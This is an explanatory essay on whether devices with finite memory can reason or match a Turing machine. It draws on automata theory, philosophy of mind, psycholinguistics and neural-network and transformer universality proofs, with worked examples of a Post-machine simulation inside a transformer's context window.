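For example, consider an automaton that checks whether two strings of 100 bits, separated by a #, are identical. By the pigeonhole proof, each possible first string must leave the automaton in a different state when it reaches the #. The automaton therefore needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If each state took up a single carbon atom, the automaton would weigh about 25 tonnes. For strings of 300 bits, it would need more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

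A Turing machine can do the same job with eight states and twenty rules:

| State | 0 | 1 | # | X | blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | X, R, q1 | X, R, q2 | #, R, q7 | – | – |
| q1 | 0, R, q1 | 1, R, q1 | #, R, q3 | – | – |
| q2 | 0, R, q2 | 1, R, q2 | #, R, q4 | – | – |
| q3 | X, L, q5 | – | – | X, R, q3 | – |
| q4 | – | X, L, q5 | – | X, R, q4 | – |
| q5 | – | – | #, L, q6 | X, L, q5 | – |
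| q6 | 0, L, q6 | 1, L, q6 | – | X, R, q0 | – |
| q7 | – | – | – | X, R, q7 | accept |

In q0 the machine crosses off the next bit of the first copy. It then carries that bit across the # in its state (q1 and q3 for a 0, q2 and q4 for a 1) and crosses off the matching bit in the second copy. It returns in q5 and q6. When the first copy has no bits left, the machine checks in q7 that the second has none either. This takes 2(n + 1)² steps for strings of n bits. For 100 bits, that is 20,402 steps, and the machine uses 202 squares of tape. The same twenty rules work for 101 bits, but the smallest automaton for 101 bits has at least twice as many states as the one for 100.

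A laptop does the task as the Turing machine does, with a short program and 100 bits of memory for x. Those 100 bits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, so the laptop has all the states that the pigeonhole proof requires, but nobody had to write a rule for each one, as they would in an automaton's transition table. The proof also implies that the laptop cannot reliably compare strings longer than about 137 billion bits if it reads them only once.

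### Halting on a fixed memory

Turing's proof that no machine solves the halting problem depends on unlimited tape. If a device has a fixed memory of n bits in all, running it for 2ⁿ steps shows whether it will ever halt. Suppose nothing from outside affects the device, so that its contents at one step determine its contents at the next. If it has not halted after 2ⁿ steps, it must have had the same contents twice, because there are only 2ⁿ possibilities, and it will repeat the same loop forever. A commenter called β-redex gave this proof on the online forum LessWrong, in a debate started by Noosphere89 (2025), *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*

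For example, a three-bit device can store a number s from 0 to 7. Suppose it halts at 7 and otherwise replaces s with the remainder when 3s + 1 is divided by 8. Starting from 6, it goes to 3, then 2, then 7, and halts. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, 4, 5 and back to 0, so it never halts. Because the device has only eight possible states, eight steps are always enough to tell whether it will halt.

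This doesn't contradict Turing, because the checker has to be bigger than the device it checks. It needs room for a copy of the device's n bits and for a counter that can reach 2ⁿ, which takes about n more bits. A checker for 16-gigabyte laptops would therefore need a little over 32 gigabytes if it worked this way. No method could make the checker much smaller than the devices it checks, because a program like G could then run on such a device and do the opposite of whatever the checker predicted.

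The method is useless in practice because it takes too many steps. The laptop's number of states has 41 billion digits, and at a billion steps per second, the number of seconds needed would have only nine fewer digits. According to Complexity Explorer, an online teaching site on complex systems, Marvin Minsky remarked that even a system of a few hundred elements would take longer than the age of the universe to go through its states. At a billion steps per second, 89 bits are enough to take that long. Minsky also warned that arguments based mainly on a machine having finitely many states "may not carry a great deal of significance".

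When programmers prove that a program halts, they reason from its code. A program that adds 1 to a 100-bit counter until it reaches the largest value will halt after about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. We know it will halt because the counter always goes up and has a largest value. This proof takes a few lines and works for a counter of any size.

Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited time. Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, distinguishes three things that can happen to a program in a fixed memory: it halts, it repeats itself, or it fills the memory. A program that fills the memory might have halted if it had had more room.

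For example, the 25-state machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A laptop running a program for the same search will either find one or reach numbers too large for its memory. If it runs out of memory, that settles the conjecture only for numbers that fit in 16 gigabytes. Whether the program finds a counterexample on this laptop is a solvable question, but a mathematician wants to know whether it would find one with unlimited memory.

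Muraleedharan proposes that a person guess how much memory a program needs, arguing that a number chosen at random from all the whole numbers will be large enough with probability 1. But nobody can choose among all whole numbers with equal chances, because infinitely many equal chances cannot add up to 1.

### Is a laptop a finite automaton?

A laptop that nobody upgrades is a finite automaton in the sense that some automaton, however enormous, would give the same outputs for the same inputs. Akhlaghpour argues that sorting machines into finite and infinite ones on these grounds is misleading, because it counts some physical limits and ignores others. A finite automaton is an idealisation too. The seven-state automaton that finds remainders on division by 7 accepts numbers of any length, so it assumes unlimited time and energy, which no real device has. If a device wears out before it can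 read more than twelve digits, a look-up table with 10¹² entries can do everything it does.

If a laptop is not a Turing machine because its memory will run out, then by the same reasoning nothing is a finite automaton, and every device is a look-up table. That classification would be correct, but it would put a pocket calculator, a laptop and a traffic light in the same class.

Akhlaghpour instead requires that a system's description not limit its memory. The remainder automaton fails this condition because its table fixes the number of states at seven. A program for comparing strings meets it, because the program stops working at some length only when the laptop runs out of memory, and it will handle longer strings on a laptop with more.

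Casares (2012), in *Proof of Church's Thesis*, calls everything in a Turing machine except the tape its *processor*, and defines a *finite Turing machine* as a processor with a tape of fixed length. Two finite machines are equivalent if they have the same processor, even if their tapes differ in length. A finite machine with a universal processor is not itself universal, because an equivalent machine with more tape can always finish some computation that it cannot. But any computation that halts uses only finitely many squares of tape, so some equivalent machine can finish it. By this definition, an ordinary computer chip is the processor of a universal machine.

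A program cannot tell whether its memory is finite or endless as long as it doesn't run out. Muraleedharan proves that no program can determine whether its tape is endless without examining all of it. A program that halts on an endless tape has examined only part of it, so it would have done exactly the same on a long enough finite tape.

In his 1967 textbook, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, Minsky wrote that one has to study infinite machines to "gain any really practical insight into real-life computers". Akhlaghpour, who quotes him, suspects that the book's title helped to spread the idea that Turing machines are unphysical.

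Running time illustrates Minsky's point. A programmer wants to know whether doubling the length of a list will double or quadruple the time it takes to sort. In a model with memory fixed at 16 gigabytes, there is a longest possible list, and every program that halts does so within some constant time. This model is accurate, but it gives no way to compare a fast program with a slow one. The model with unlimited memory does, and its predictions hold on real laptops until the memory is full.

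How much memory a machine has also depends partly on where we choose to draw its boundary. We could count only the laptop, or include the drive plugged into it and the drives its owner might buy next year. The essay *The Treatment of Language* argues that no instrument could detect whether a machine is finite or infinite, since people supply its input, protect it from interference and interpret its output. That goes too far, because we can count memory chips once we decide which ones to include.

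### Fixed addresses and added storage

One objection is that real computers are limited even if only limits in the machine's description count. Another commenter on Noosphere89's post, jbash, gave the example of the 6502, a processor in many home computers of the 1970s and 1980s. It selects a byte of memory by sending the byte's number, its *address*, along 16 wires. Sixteen wires can carry only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different numbers, so a program cannot use more than 64 kilobytes of memory at once, however many memory chips are installed. Programs on a modern laptop use 64-bit addresses, which could number about a billion times as many bytes as 16 gigabytes, but the design still sets a fixed limit.

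Noosphere89 replied that the relevant question is whether the same code can solve larger problems when it gets more memory and time. Programming languages such as Lisp set no limit on the length of a list or the size of a number. jbash answered that any actual Lisp system will crash if a list keeps growing.

Noosphere89's reply is stronger if the added storage needs no addresses. Suppose the user keeps disks in two piles, one on each side of the laptop. The program reads the disk in the drive, writes on it, and prompts the user for the next or previous disk, without ever numbering them. Each disk then acts as one square of a Turing machine's tape, holding one of an enormous but finite number of symbols. The laptop, with its 16 gigabytes and 64-bit addresses, supplies the states and the table. Whenever a pile runs out, the user adds a blank disk. A 6502 with a floppy drive could work the same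 way.

Computer operators did something similar when computers had very little memory. To merge two sorted reels of magnetic tape of any length into one, a program needs memory for only one record from each. It compares the two records, writes the smaller to a third reel, and reads the next one from the reel that record came from.

jbash had anticipated a tape drive, and pointed out that there would still be a limit to how much tape it could have. This is true, and no single device will ever run every program that a Turing machine can. β-redex made the same point about the number of atoms in the universe. But this limit is no longer in the processor or the program. Noosphere89 came to see the disagreement as largely one of definition: jbash meant a particular device with its present memory, and Noosphere89 meant a design that can use whatever memory it gets.

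### Does reasoning need more than a finite automaton?

The finitude argument depends on confusing these two meanings. A laptop is a finite automaton in that its present memory is limited. The premise that reasoning needs more than a finite automaton is plausible only when we think of a device whose *rules* limit its memory, such as the four-state automaton that cannot tell ab from aab. Such a device cannot write down intermediate results, so it's easy to believe that it cannot reason, but a laptop can write them down until it has filled 137 billion bits.

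Every proof anyone has checked and every plan anyone has made took finitely many steps and a finite amount of memory, so some sufficiently large automaton could have done the same. Anyone who insists on the first meaning, and says that reasoning requires more than any fixed amount of memory, would therefore have to say that nobody reasons about small problems unless they could also handle problems too large for the universe to hold. That would exclude people too, since nothing in the argument is specific to silicon.

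The philosopher Ned Block described a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that tests the premise in another way. Programmers list every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. When a judge types a first message, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it and replies with the second message from one of them. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three messages, and so on. For an hour it converses as sensibly as a person. Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they made the list.

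If the judge types only 400 characters, and English carries about one bit of information per character, as Claude Shannon estimated, the list would have to cover about 2⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰, things the judge might sensibly type. Block accepted that nobody could build such a machine. He needed it only to be logically possible, because he was arguing against the view that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to give sensible answers.

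The number of states a machine has doesn't show whether it can reason. Fifty bytes of the laptop's memory have as many possible contents as this machine has possible conversations, so by that measure an idle laptop would be far better qualified to reason than a machine that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour. The two differ in how they produce their behaviour.

The premise is doubtful whether or not Block was right. If he was wrong and only behaviour matters, a machine with a finite list of conversations would reason for an hour, so reasoning for an hour would not need more than a finite automaton. If he was right, intelligence depends on the process inside the machine. We learn nothing about that process from knowing that some finite automaton would give the same outputs, because this is true of Block's list, of a laptop running a program, and of a person who talks for an hour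 and then stops.

A rough way to tell these processes apart is to make the problem longer and supply more blank memory. A list of the sums of numbers up to 999 doesn't contain the answer to 1,000 + 1, and more blank paper won't supply it, but the adding machine can work it out with the same rules. Block's machine would have nothing to send in the sixty-first minute. The test detects whether a device has a method that goes beyond the cases its makers stored in it. It doesn't define reasoning, since an adder passes it and few people would say that an adder reasons.

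Some critics of language models do object to how the models produce text. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) treats a model as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text based on a limited stretch of preceding text. On this view, outputs that look like reasoning reflect statistical regularities. Højer's description includes a finite limit, but more memory would not answer the objection. Whether language models are finite automata in the damaging sense is a separate question that depends on what they can write down and read again.

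### Searle and Penrose

Two better-known arguments that computers can't think often appear alongside the argument from finite memory, but neither depends on memory limits. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules about the shapes of symbols is not enough to understand what they mean.

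The argument applies to a Turing machine with endless tape as well as to a laptop, because an unlimited supply of paper in the room would not affect it. Searle still believed that a physical device can think. He thought brains are machines that think because of what their biology causes, not because of any program they run. The usual reply to his argument is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand.

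The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work that human understanding is not a computation. Muraleedharan traces the reasoning to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to similar arguments by the philosopher John Lucas. Suppose a machine could prove exactly the mathematical statements that people can know to be true. If the machine's system of proof is consistent, Gödel's method yields a true statement that the machine cannot prove. Penrose claimed that people can see this statement is true, so the machine does not match them. He proposed that the difference comes from quantum processes in the brain that no Turing machine can simulate.

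Penrose argues that even a Turing machine can't do everything a mind can, whereas the finitude argument is that a laptop falls short of a Turing machine. The best-known objection to Penrose is that people can see that Gödel's statement is true only if they know that the system is consistent. Nobody has shown that people could know this about a system complicated enough to match everything mathematicians can do.

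## The brain without pencil and paper

Penrose thought that people can do more than any Turing machine, but if the finitude argument is right, they can do less. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and an estimated 100 trillion connections between them. If each connection stored four bits, the brain would hold 50 terabytes, about as much as the memory of 3,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. That is still finite, so the argument implies that a person without pencil and paper cannot reason. Hardly anyone accepts this, but it is harder to say whether the brain's *rules* limit its memory, as the rules of a four-state automaton do. Linguists took up a version of this question in the 1950s.

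### Is English a regular language?

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that no finite automaton can produce all the sentences of English and nothing else. His examples included the patterns "if … then …" and "either … or …", which can be nested inside each other, as in "If either the train is late or the road is closed, then we will stay." After "late", the speaker still has to say "or" and "then", in that order. Each further level of nesting adds another word to remember, and the speaker has to say the most recently added one first. An automaton can keep track of these words only through its state, so it fails for the same reason it fails to match 0s with 1s.

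Pullum (2011), in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures*, doubts that Chomsky ever gave a sound proof, in this paper or in his 1957 book. One problem is that "if" doesn't require "then", since "If it rains, we will stay" is a good sentence. The other is that a regular language can contain patterns that are not regular. The set of all strings of 0s and 1s is regular, yet it includes every string that the ten-rule machine accepts. Finding a non-regular pattern in English therefore doesn't prove that English is not regular, unless the method used to isolate the pattern could not have made it non-regular.

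By the usual rules of grammar, no finite automaton can recognise exactly the sentences of English. This can be shown using only strings that consist of "the boy", any number of copies of "that the girl", any number of copies of "knew", and finally "smiled". "The boy that the girl knew smiled" is a sentence, and so is "The boy that the girl that the girl knew knew smiled", but a string with different numbers of "that the girl" and "knew" is not. A finite automaton can easily check whether a string has this form, so an automaton that recognised English could be given more states to check the form at the same time. It would then accept exactly the strings of this form in which the two numbers are equal, which the pigeonhole proof shows is impossible.

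This argument still depends on the premise that the string with a hundred copies of "that the girl" and a hundred of "knew" is an English sentence, but no English speaker would recognise it as one.

### Where speakers give up

Speakers have trouble long before a hundred levels. *The language faculty that wasn't*, a paper on how people process nested structure, compares two sentences with roughly the same meaning:

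- The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away.
- The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away.

The first sentence is easy to understand, but the second, which has two levels of nesting, is nearly unintelligible. In experiments, people read sentences like the second with the intonation of a list of random words. They struggle to memorise or paraphrase these sentences, and judge them ungrammatical. Training and extra clues from the meaning help only a little.

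Readers can lose track of how many verbs a sentence needs. *An interference account of the missing-VP effect* gives the example "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." The sentence seems easier without "admitted", although "the nurse" then has no verb. Two levels of nested clauses are sometimes manageable, as in "The reporter who everyone that I met trusts said the president won't resign", but people seem unable to understand or produce three or more.

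Perhaps speakers are finite automata and English consists of the sentences they can process. Kornai argues in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy* that natural languages are regular, partly on the basis of a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in which nerve cells are on/off switches. A fixed number of switches has a fixed number of states, as a finite automaton does.

Chomsky had already considered the simplest version of this view, which sets a maximum length for sentences. He agreed that a finite automaton could then generate them all, since a list of the permitted sentences would count as one. But he thought such an automaton would be too complicated to be useful, and that the point of a grammar is to describe the processes by which people form sentences.

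### Competence and performance

Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller reconciled the unlimited grammar with the limited speaker by separating *competence*, the rules a person knows, from *performance*, what the person manages to do with them. *Finitary Models of Language Users* (Miller and Chomsky, 1963) compares two devices that do arithmetic. One contains the general rules but has little working space, so it can do only small sums. The other was designed to do only those sums. The two behave identically until someone gives them more memory. The first can then do larger sums without further instruction, while the second needs a redesign.

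Miller and Chomsky held that only the first device is a realistic model of a person, because people perform better with memory aids. A person with pencil and paper can do longer multiplications using the same rules.

They applied the same idea to language. For a large class of grammars, they described a procedure that takes the grammar and a number m, and builds a finite device that analyses sentences with up to m levels of nesting. A larger m gives the device more working space but no new rules. The device also predicts which sentences will be hard. A long chain like the one about the mouse needs no more memory than a short one, because the listener finishes each clause before the next begins, whereas nesting leaves clauses unfinished. English has ways to avoid nesting, such as saying "it is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left" instead of "that the fact that he left was unfortunate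 is obvious".

The sentence about the dog is easy to work out with a pencil. A reader can cross off the first verb, "bit", with the nearest noun before it, "the mouse". The next verb, "chased", goes with the nearest remaining noun, "the cat", which leaves "the dog" with "ran away". The method works for fifty levels as well as for two, and it uses marks much as the ten-rule machine does.

A sceptic could answer that this is solving a puzzle, not understanding a sentence. Christiansen (1994), in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, rejects the distinction between competence and performance, and suggests that certain finite automata, in the form of neural networks, probably have enough power to process and acquire linguistic structure. *The language faculty that wasn't* holds that a theory should explain the ability people actually show. The distinction is risky because one can excuse any failure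 by blaming memory. It is well supported only where extra memory demonstrably extends what people can do, as it plainly does in arithmetic. The case is weaker for nested sentences.

### A memory apart from the rules

If people know general rules, the brain has to store what those rules work on. In *Memory and the computational brain*, the cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel and his co-author Adam Philip King argue that this takes a read/write memory like a computer's, which lets the brain write down a value, find it again by its address, and supply it to a procedure that works for any value. They build up to such a machine in stages, starting with look-up tables, then adding states to make a finite automaton, and then adding registers, which store values.

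Gallistel relies heavily on experiments with animals, according to the notes to a Brain Science Podcast (2010) interview. Scrub jays, for instance, hide food in many places and remember what they hid, where, and how long ago. Suppose a bird knows 100 hiding places and has to be able to fly straight from any one to any other. It could store a direction for each trip, which makes 100 × 99 = 9,900 directions, and a new hiding place would add 200 more. Or it could store two coordinates for each place, 200 numbers in all, and work out any direction by subtraction. A new place would then add two numbers. But to do the subtraction, the bird has to fetch the coordinates of whichever two places it needs, which requires a memory with addresses.

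Most neural network models learn by changing the strengths of their connections, which also determine how the network responds to signals. In Turing machine terms, experience changes the table of rules, and there is no tape. Gallistel and King conclude that neuroscientists have yet to find the mechanism that makes the brain a computer.

The usual reply is that changing connections is enough. Chaudhuri and Fiete (2016), reviewing how the brain stores information, define memory as any change in a neural system's activity or connections that outlasts its trigger. By this definition the changed connections are already a memory, and any later signal that passes through them reads it. A critical review of Gallistel and King's book, *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), argues that they attack a straw man. It says that most cognitive neuroscientists do believe the brain stores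 representations, and that nobody has shown the known mechanisms to be too weak for the tasks in the book.

Turing's universal machine gives the connectionists some support, because it keeps another machine's rules on its tape as data. The border between rules and data depends on how one describes a machine, so a network that could set some of its connections quickly and use them later as stored values would have a read/write memory. But the changes in those connections must do more than last. The state of a four-state automaton also outlasts the symbol that caused it, and this doesn't let the automaton subtract one stored position from another. Gallistel and King seem right about what a general procedure needs, but they have not shown that connections cannot provide it. Even if connections can provide it, a fixed number of them, each with a limited number of distinguishable strengths, can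 hold only a fixed amount of information.

### A tape inside a number

A network of fixed size could still have unlimited memory if a single unit could store an unlimited amount of information. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that such networks can simulate every Turing machine. Their networks are *recurrent*, meaning that the units' outputs at one step are among their inputs at the next. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results, plus a constant. It then applies a function σ (sigma), which changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1 and leaves numbers in between unchanged.

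The network stores the tape as two *stacks*, piles in which only the top item can be added, read or removed. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the head, with the nearest on top. The other holds the scanned symbol and everything to its right, with the scanned symbol on top. When the head moves right, the network removes the top symbol from the right-hand stack and adds the newly written symbol to the left-hand one.

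Each stack is stored as a number q between 0 and 1. Siegelmann and Sontag wrote q in base 4 and turned each bit b into the digit 2b + 1, so a 0 becomes a 1 and a 1 becomes a 3. The top of the stack is the first digit after the point. The stack 1, 0, 1 has the digits 3, 1, 3, so q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | σ(4q − 2) | 4 × 55/64 − 2 = 1.4375, which σ changes to 1 |
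| Pop (remove) the top bit b | 4q − 2b − 1 | 7/16, the stack 0, 1 |
| Push (add) a bit b | q/4 + (2b + 1)/4 | 119/256 after pushing a 0, the stack 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Check that the stack is not empty | σ(4q) | 1 (an empty stack would give 0) |

In base 4, multiplying by 4 moves every digit one place to the left, and dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, which makes room for a new one.

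Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between the values of q for a top bit of 0 and those for a top bit of 1, so the bit can be read. If the top bit is 0, q is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. In ordinary binary, the stack 1 would be 0.1, which is one half, and the stack 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 would be 0.01111, which is just below it. With longer stacks, the two cases could get arbitrarily close, and no fixed set of weights could always tell them apart.

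Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine. The network's running time is proportional to the Turing machine's. If its units could only be on or off, like those of McCulloch and Pitts, it would be a finite automaton, so its unlimited memory is entirely in the digits of its activations. The weights have to be fractions because a network with arbitrary real weights could also compute functions that no Turing machine can. A single weight with infinitely many digits can contain an endless list of answers.

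### How much fits in the number

Computers normally store such a number with 53 binary digits of precision. Each base-4 digit takes up two of them and encodes one bit of the stack, so one number holds about 26 bits. The ten-rule machine has five tape symbols, which take three bits each, so the stack can hold only eight squares of its tape.

A nerve cell would do much worse. If one could set and measure its voltage to one part in a thousand, it would hold about ten bits, or five symbols. Akhlaghpour estimates that a physical quantity can realistically supply no more than a few dozen bits. Every pop also multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one part in a billion becomes larger than the whole stack after 15 pops in a row.

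*A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (Stogin, Mali and Giles, 2020) describes a network that represents its stack explicitly, and proves that the stack remains stable after arbitrarily many operations. This prevents errors from accumulating, but it does so by adding a stack to the network, which is close to what Gallistel and King said was missing.

### Moore's conjecture

Even a network with no noise and perfect precision can fail if one weight is slightly wrong. Suppose each push multiplies q by 0.2501 instead of 0.25. Pushing a bit and then popping it should leave the rest of the stack unchanged, but now it multiplies the rest by 4 × 0.2501 = 1.0004. If the rest of the stack holds 0, 1, which is encoded as 7/16, its value exceeds one half after 334 such pairs of operations, and its top bit no longer reads as 0. A smaller error would only delay the failure.

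A system is *structurally stable* if a small enough change in its equations leaves its behaviour essentially the same. The physicist Cristopher Moore was the first to show that systems described by a fixed number of quantities can simulate Turing machines. He also argued that we should expect to find or build only the structurally stable ones, and conjectured that none of those is universal. When Akhlaghpour wrote about the conjecture in 2020, nobody had refuted it, and every known universal system of this kind was structurally unstable.

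The conjecture is plausible because the standard way to correct small errors limits how much a memory cell can store. A laptop's memory chip keeps resetting each cell to the nearest permitted value, so errors don't build up. But each cell can then hold only a few different values, and storing more takes more cells. If Moore is right, a brain with a fixed number of nerve cells can't get around this limit by storing a tape in the exact level of their activity.

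The conjecture doesn't apply if the number of parts can grow. Akhlaghpour mentions that a brain could build new parts as it computes, or have a large reserve of identical, dormant parts that its rules can recruit without specifying how many there are. In 2020 Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues modelled the tape of a Turing machine with groups of nerve cells, but something outside the model had to act as the head. In a 2014 system by Alex Graves and colleagues, a neural network acts as the head, but the memory is not a neural network. Akhlaghpour knew of no biologically plausible model that combined a neural head with a neural memory.

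### A tape made of RNA

Akhlaghpour looks for the growing memory in molecules instead. RNA, a close relative of DNA, is a chain built from four kinds of unit, so it resembles a tape with four symbols. A cell can lengthen the chain by adding units, which meets the requirement Akhlaghpour calls *memory expansion*.

An enzyme that worked like a universal Turing machine would have to be implausibly large and complicated, so Akhlaghpour uses *combinatory logic*, a relative of the lambda calculus. It computes by rewriting strings, and two rules are enough for everything computable:

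- K x y becomes x
- S x y z becomes x z (y z)

For example, the string S K K a becomes K a (K a) and then a. In the model, separate enzymes carry out the rules by cutting RNA strands and joining them at fixed distances from marker sequences. The strand folds back on itself to match each opening bracket with its closing one.

Nobody has observed cells computing in this way, so it remains a hypothesis. Akhlaghpour shows that ordinary molecular operations would be enough. As support for the hypothesis, Akhlaghpour notes that cells copy most of the human genome into RNA, but only about 1.74% of it ends up in the mature messenger RNA from which cells make proteins. Akhlaghpour suggests that the rest contains data and programs. Proponents of "junk DNA" think that at most 15% of the genome has any function, and that most of the copying is noise. Akhlaghpour also argues that universality is so easy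 to achieve once memory can grow that evolution would probably have found it. But evolution may still not have found it, and an animal may never need a computation that its fixed memory can't hold.

### The person who uses paper

People can also expand their memory by writing things down, as Turing's clerk does. If people need expandable memory to reason at all, it matters whether the paper is part of the thinker.

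The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her, even though it is outside his body.

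Clark and Chalmers counted only some writing as part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what it says. He also wrote the information in it himself, although they were less sure that this is necessary. A scrap of paper used for one multiplication and then thrown away meets these conditions less well.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something doesn't become part of a mind merely because the mind constantly interacts with it. They say the notebook is a tool Otto uses to think, and its marks have meaning only because people have agreed on it.

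The two sides set the boundary of the system in different places, and a Turing machine allows the same choice. The usual definition counts the tape as part of the machine, while Casares's "processor" is everything except the tape. Either way, a person with paper can do sums that the same person cannot do without it.

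## A transformer that uses its context window as a tape

A language model can read back what it has written, much as a person rereads notes, because its earlier output is part of the input from which it predicts what comes next. Most current language models are *transformers*, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer takes a row of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list, and produces one more. The new token joins the row, and the transformer runs again. The *context window* is the stretch of text, counted in tokens, that the model can read when it produces the next token.

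The model turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. In each layer, *attention* scores the tokens in the window and copies information from those with high scores. A *feed-forward network* then transforms each vector separately. Training sets the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine the scores and transformations, and these parameters stay the same while the model writes. *Numerical precision* is the number of bits the computer uses for each number, commonly 16 or 8.

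Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Writing this text lets a model run its layers as many times as a problem needs. The parameters are a fixed set of rules, like a transition table, so if a transformer has a memory that can grow, it is most likely the text.

In 2021 Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved that transformers that write in this way can simulate every Turing machine, with one token per step. In their construction, the window had to cover the input and everything written since, and the precision had to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Picking out one position among a million, for example, takes about 20 bits. Precision grows at the same rate in William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's 2024 construction, while one that Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues published in 2020 put no limit on it. Zhiyuan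 Li and colleagues kept the precision fixed in 2024 but needed longer vectors instead. In all of these constructions, longer computations needed a bigger model. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) showed that the precision and the number of parameters can stay fixed while only the window grows.

### A tape in a queue

Li and Wang's proof uses a machine that resembles a transformer more closely than a Turing machine does. A *Post machine* is a finite automaton with a queue of symbols. At each step it removes the symbol at the front of the queue, looks up that symbol and its current state in its table, adds a symbol at the rear and goes into the next state. It is named after Emil Post, whose tag systems also delete letters from the front of a word and add others at the end.

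The queue stores a Turing machine's tape as if the tape's two ends were joined in a ring, starting from the square under the head. Suppose the tape holds A B C D and the head is on B. The queue is then B C D A from front to rear. One symbol also needs a mark to show where the tape begins. To write X over B and move right, the Post machine removes B from the front and adds X at the rear. This leaves C, the symbol now under the head, at the front.

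Moving left is harder, because the symbol on the left is now at the rear, and the machine has to go round the whole queue to reach it. It also has to recognise that symbol when it arrives. One way is to keep each symbol in the state for a step before putting it back, a trick from Li and Wang's *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025). Suppose the machine has to write Y over C and move left. It removes C, adds a marker # and keeps Y in its state. At each later step, it adds the symbol it was keeping and keeps the one it has just removed:

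| Step | Removed | Added | Kept in the state | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | X | – | C D A X |
| 2 | C | # | Y | D A X # |
| 3 | D | Y | D | A X # Y |
| 4 | A | D | A | X # Y D |
| 5 | X | A | X | # Y D A |

When the marker reaches the front, the machine is keeping X, the symbol to the left of Y. If the next rule writes Z over X and moves right, the machine removes the marker and adds Z to the end, which leaves Y D A Z.

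The Post machine's state needs to record at most the Turing machine's state and one symbol, so the table is finite. A move to the right takes one step, and a move to the left takes as many steps as the queue has symbols. If the Turing machine takes t steps and uses s squares, the Post machine takes at most about t × s steps.

### One token for each step of the queue

In Li and Wang's transformer, the context window is the Post machine's queue. Each token stands for a symbol and a state of the machine. Whenever the transformer produces a token, the oldest one drops out of the window. The next step depends on the oldest token's symbol and the current state, which is in the newest token. The transformer doesn't use the states in the other tokens, which are out of date.

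Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens in the window, so designers add a *position code*, numbers that depend on where a token is. Li and Wang's code is 2 for the oldest token in a full window, 1 for the newest and 0 for all the others, and these numbers also serve as the attention scores. The proof uses *hardmax*, a rule that gives all the weight to the highest score, so attention copies only the oldest token's symbol.

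Suppose there are three symbols (0, 1 and blank) and four states, written as two bits. Each vector then has ten numbers. If the newest token has the symbol 1 and the state 10, and the oldest has the symbol 0, the calculation is:

| | Constant | Own symbol | Own state | Copied symbol | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest token | 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Added by attention | 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 2 |
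| Sum | 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 3 |

The feed-forward network implements the transition table. It takes the state 10 and the copied symbol 0 from the sum and outputs the token with the new symbol and the new state. It has to distinguish only 4 × 3 = 12 cases, however long the window is. The 3 in the last place indicates that the window is full. Before the window is full, no token is far enough back to have the code 2, so the newest token gets the highest score, the last place holds 1 + 1 = 2, and the network outputs blanks.

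This transformer has one layer and one *attention head* (a copy of the attention mechanism, unrelated to the head of a Turing machine). None of the numbers in the vectors above exceeds 3, so a longer input doesn't require more bits per number.

### Window length and space

Li and Wang write WINDOW[s(n)] for the class of yes/no problems that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can solve using a window proportional to s(n), where n is the length of the input. SPACE[s(n)] is the class that a Turing machine can solve using a number of squares proportional to s(n). They proved that if s(n) is at least n and never decreases, then

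WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

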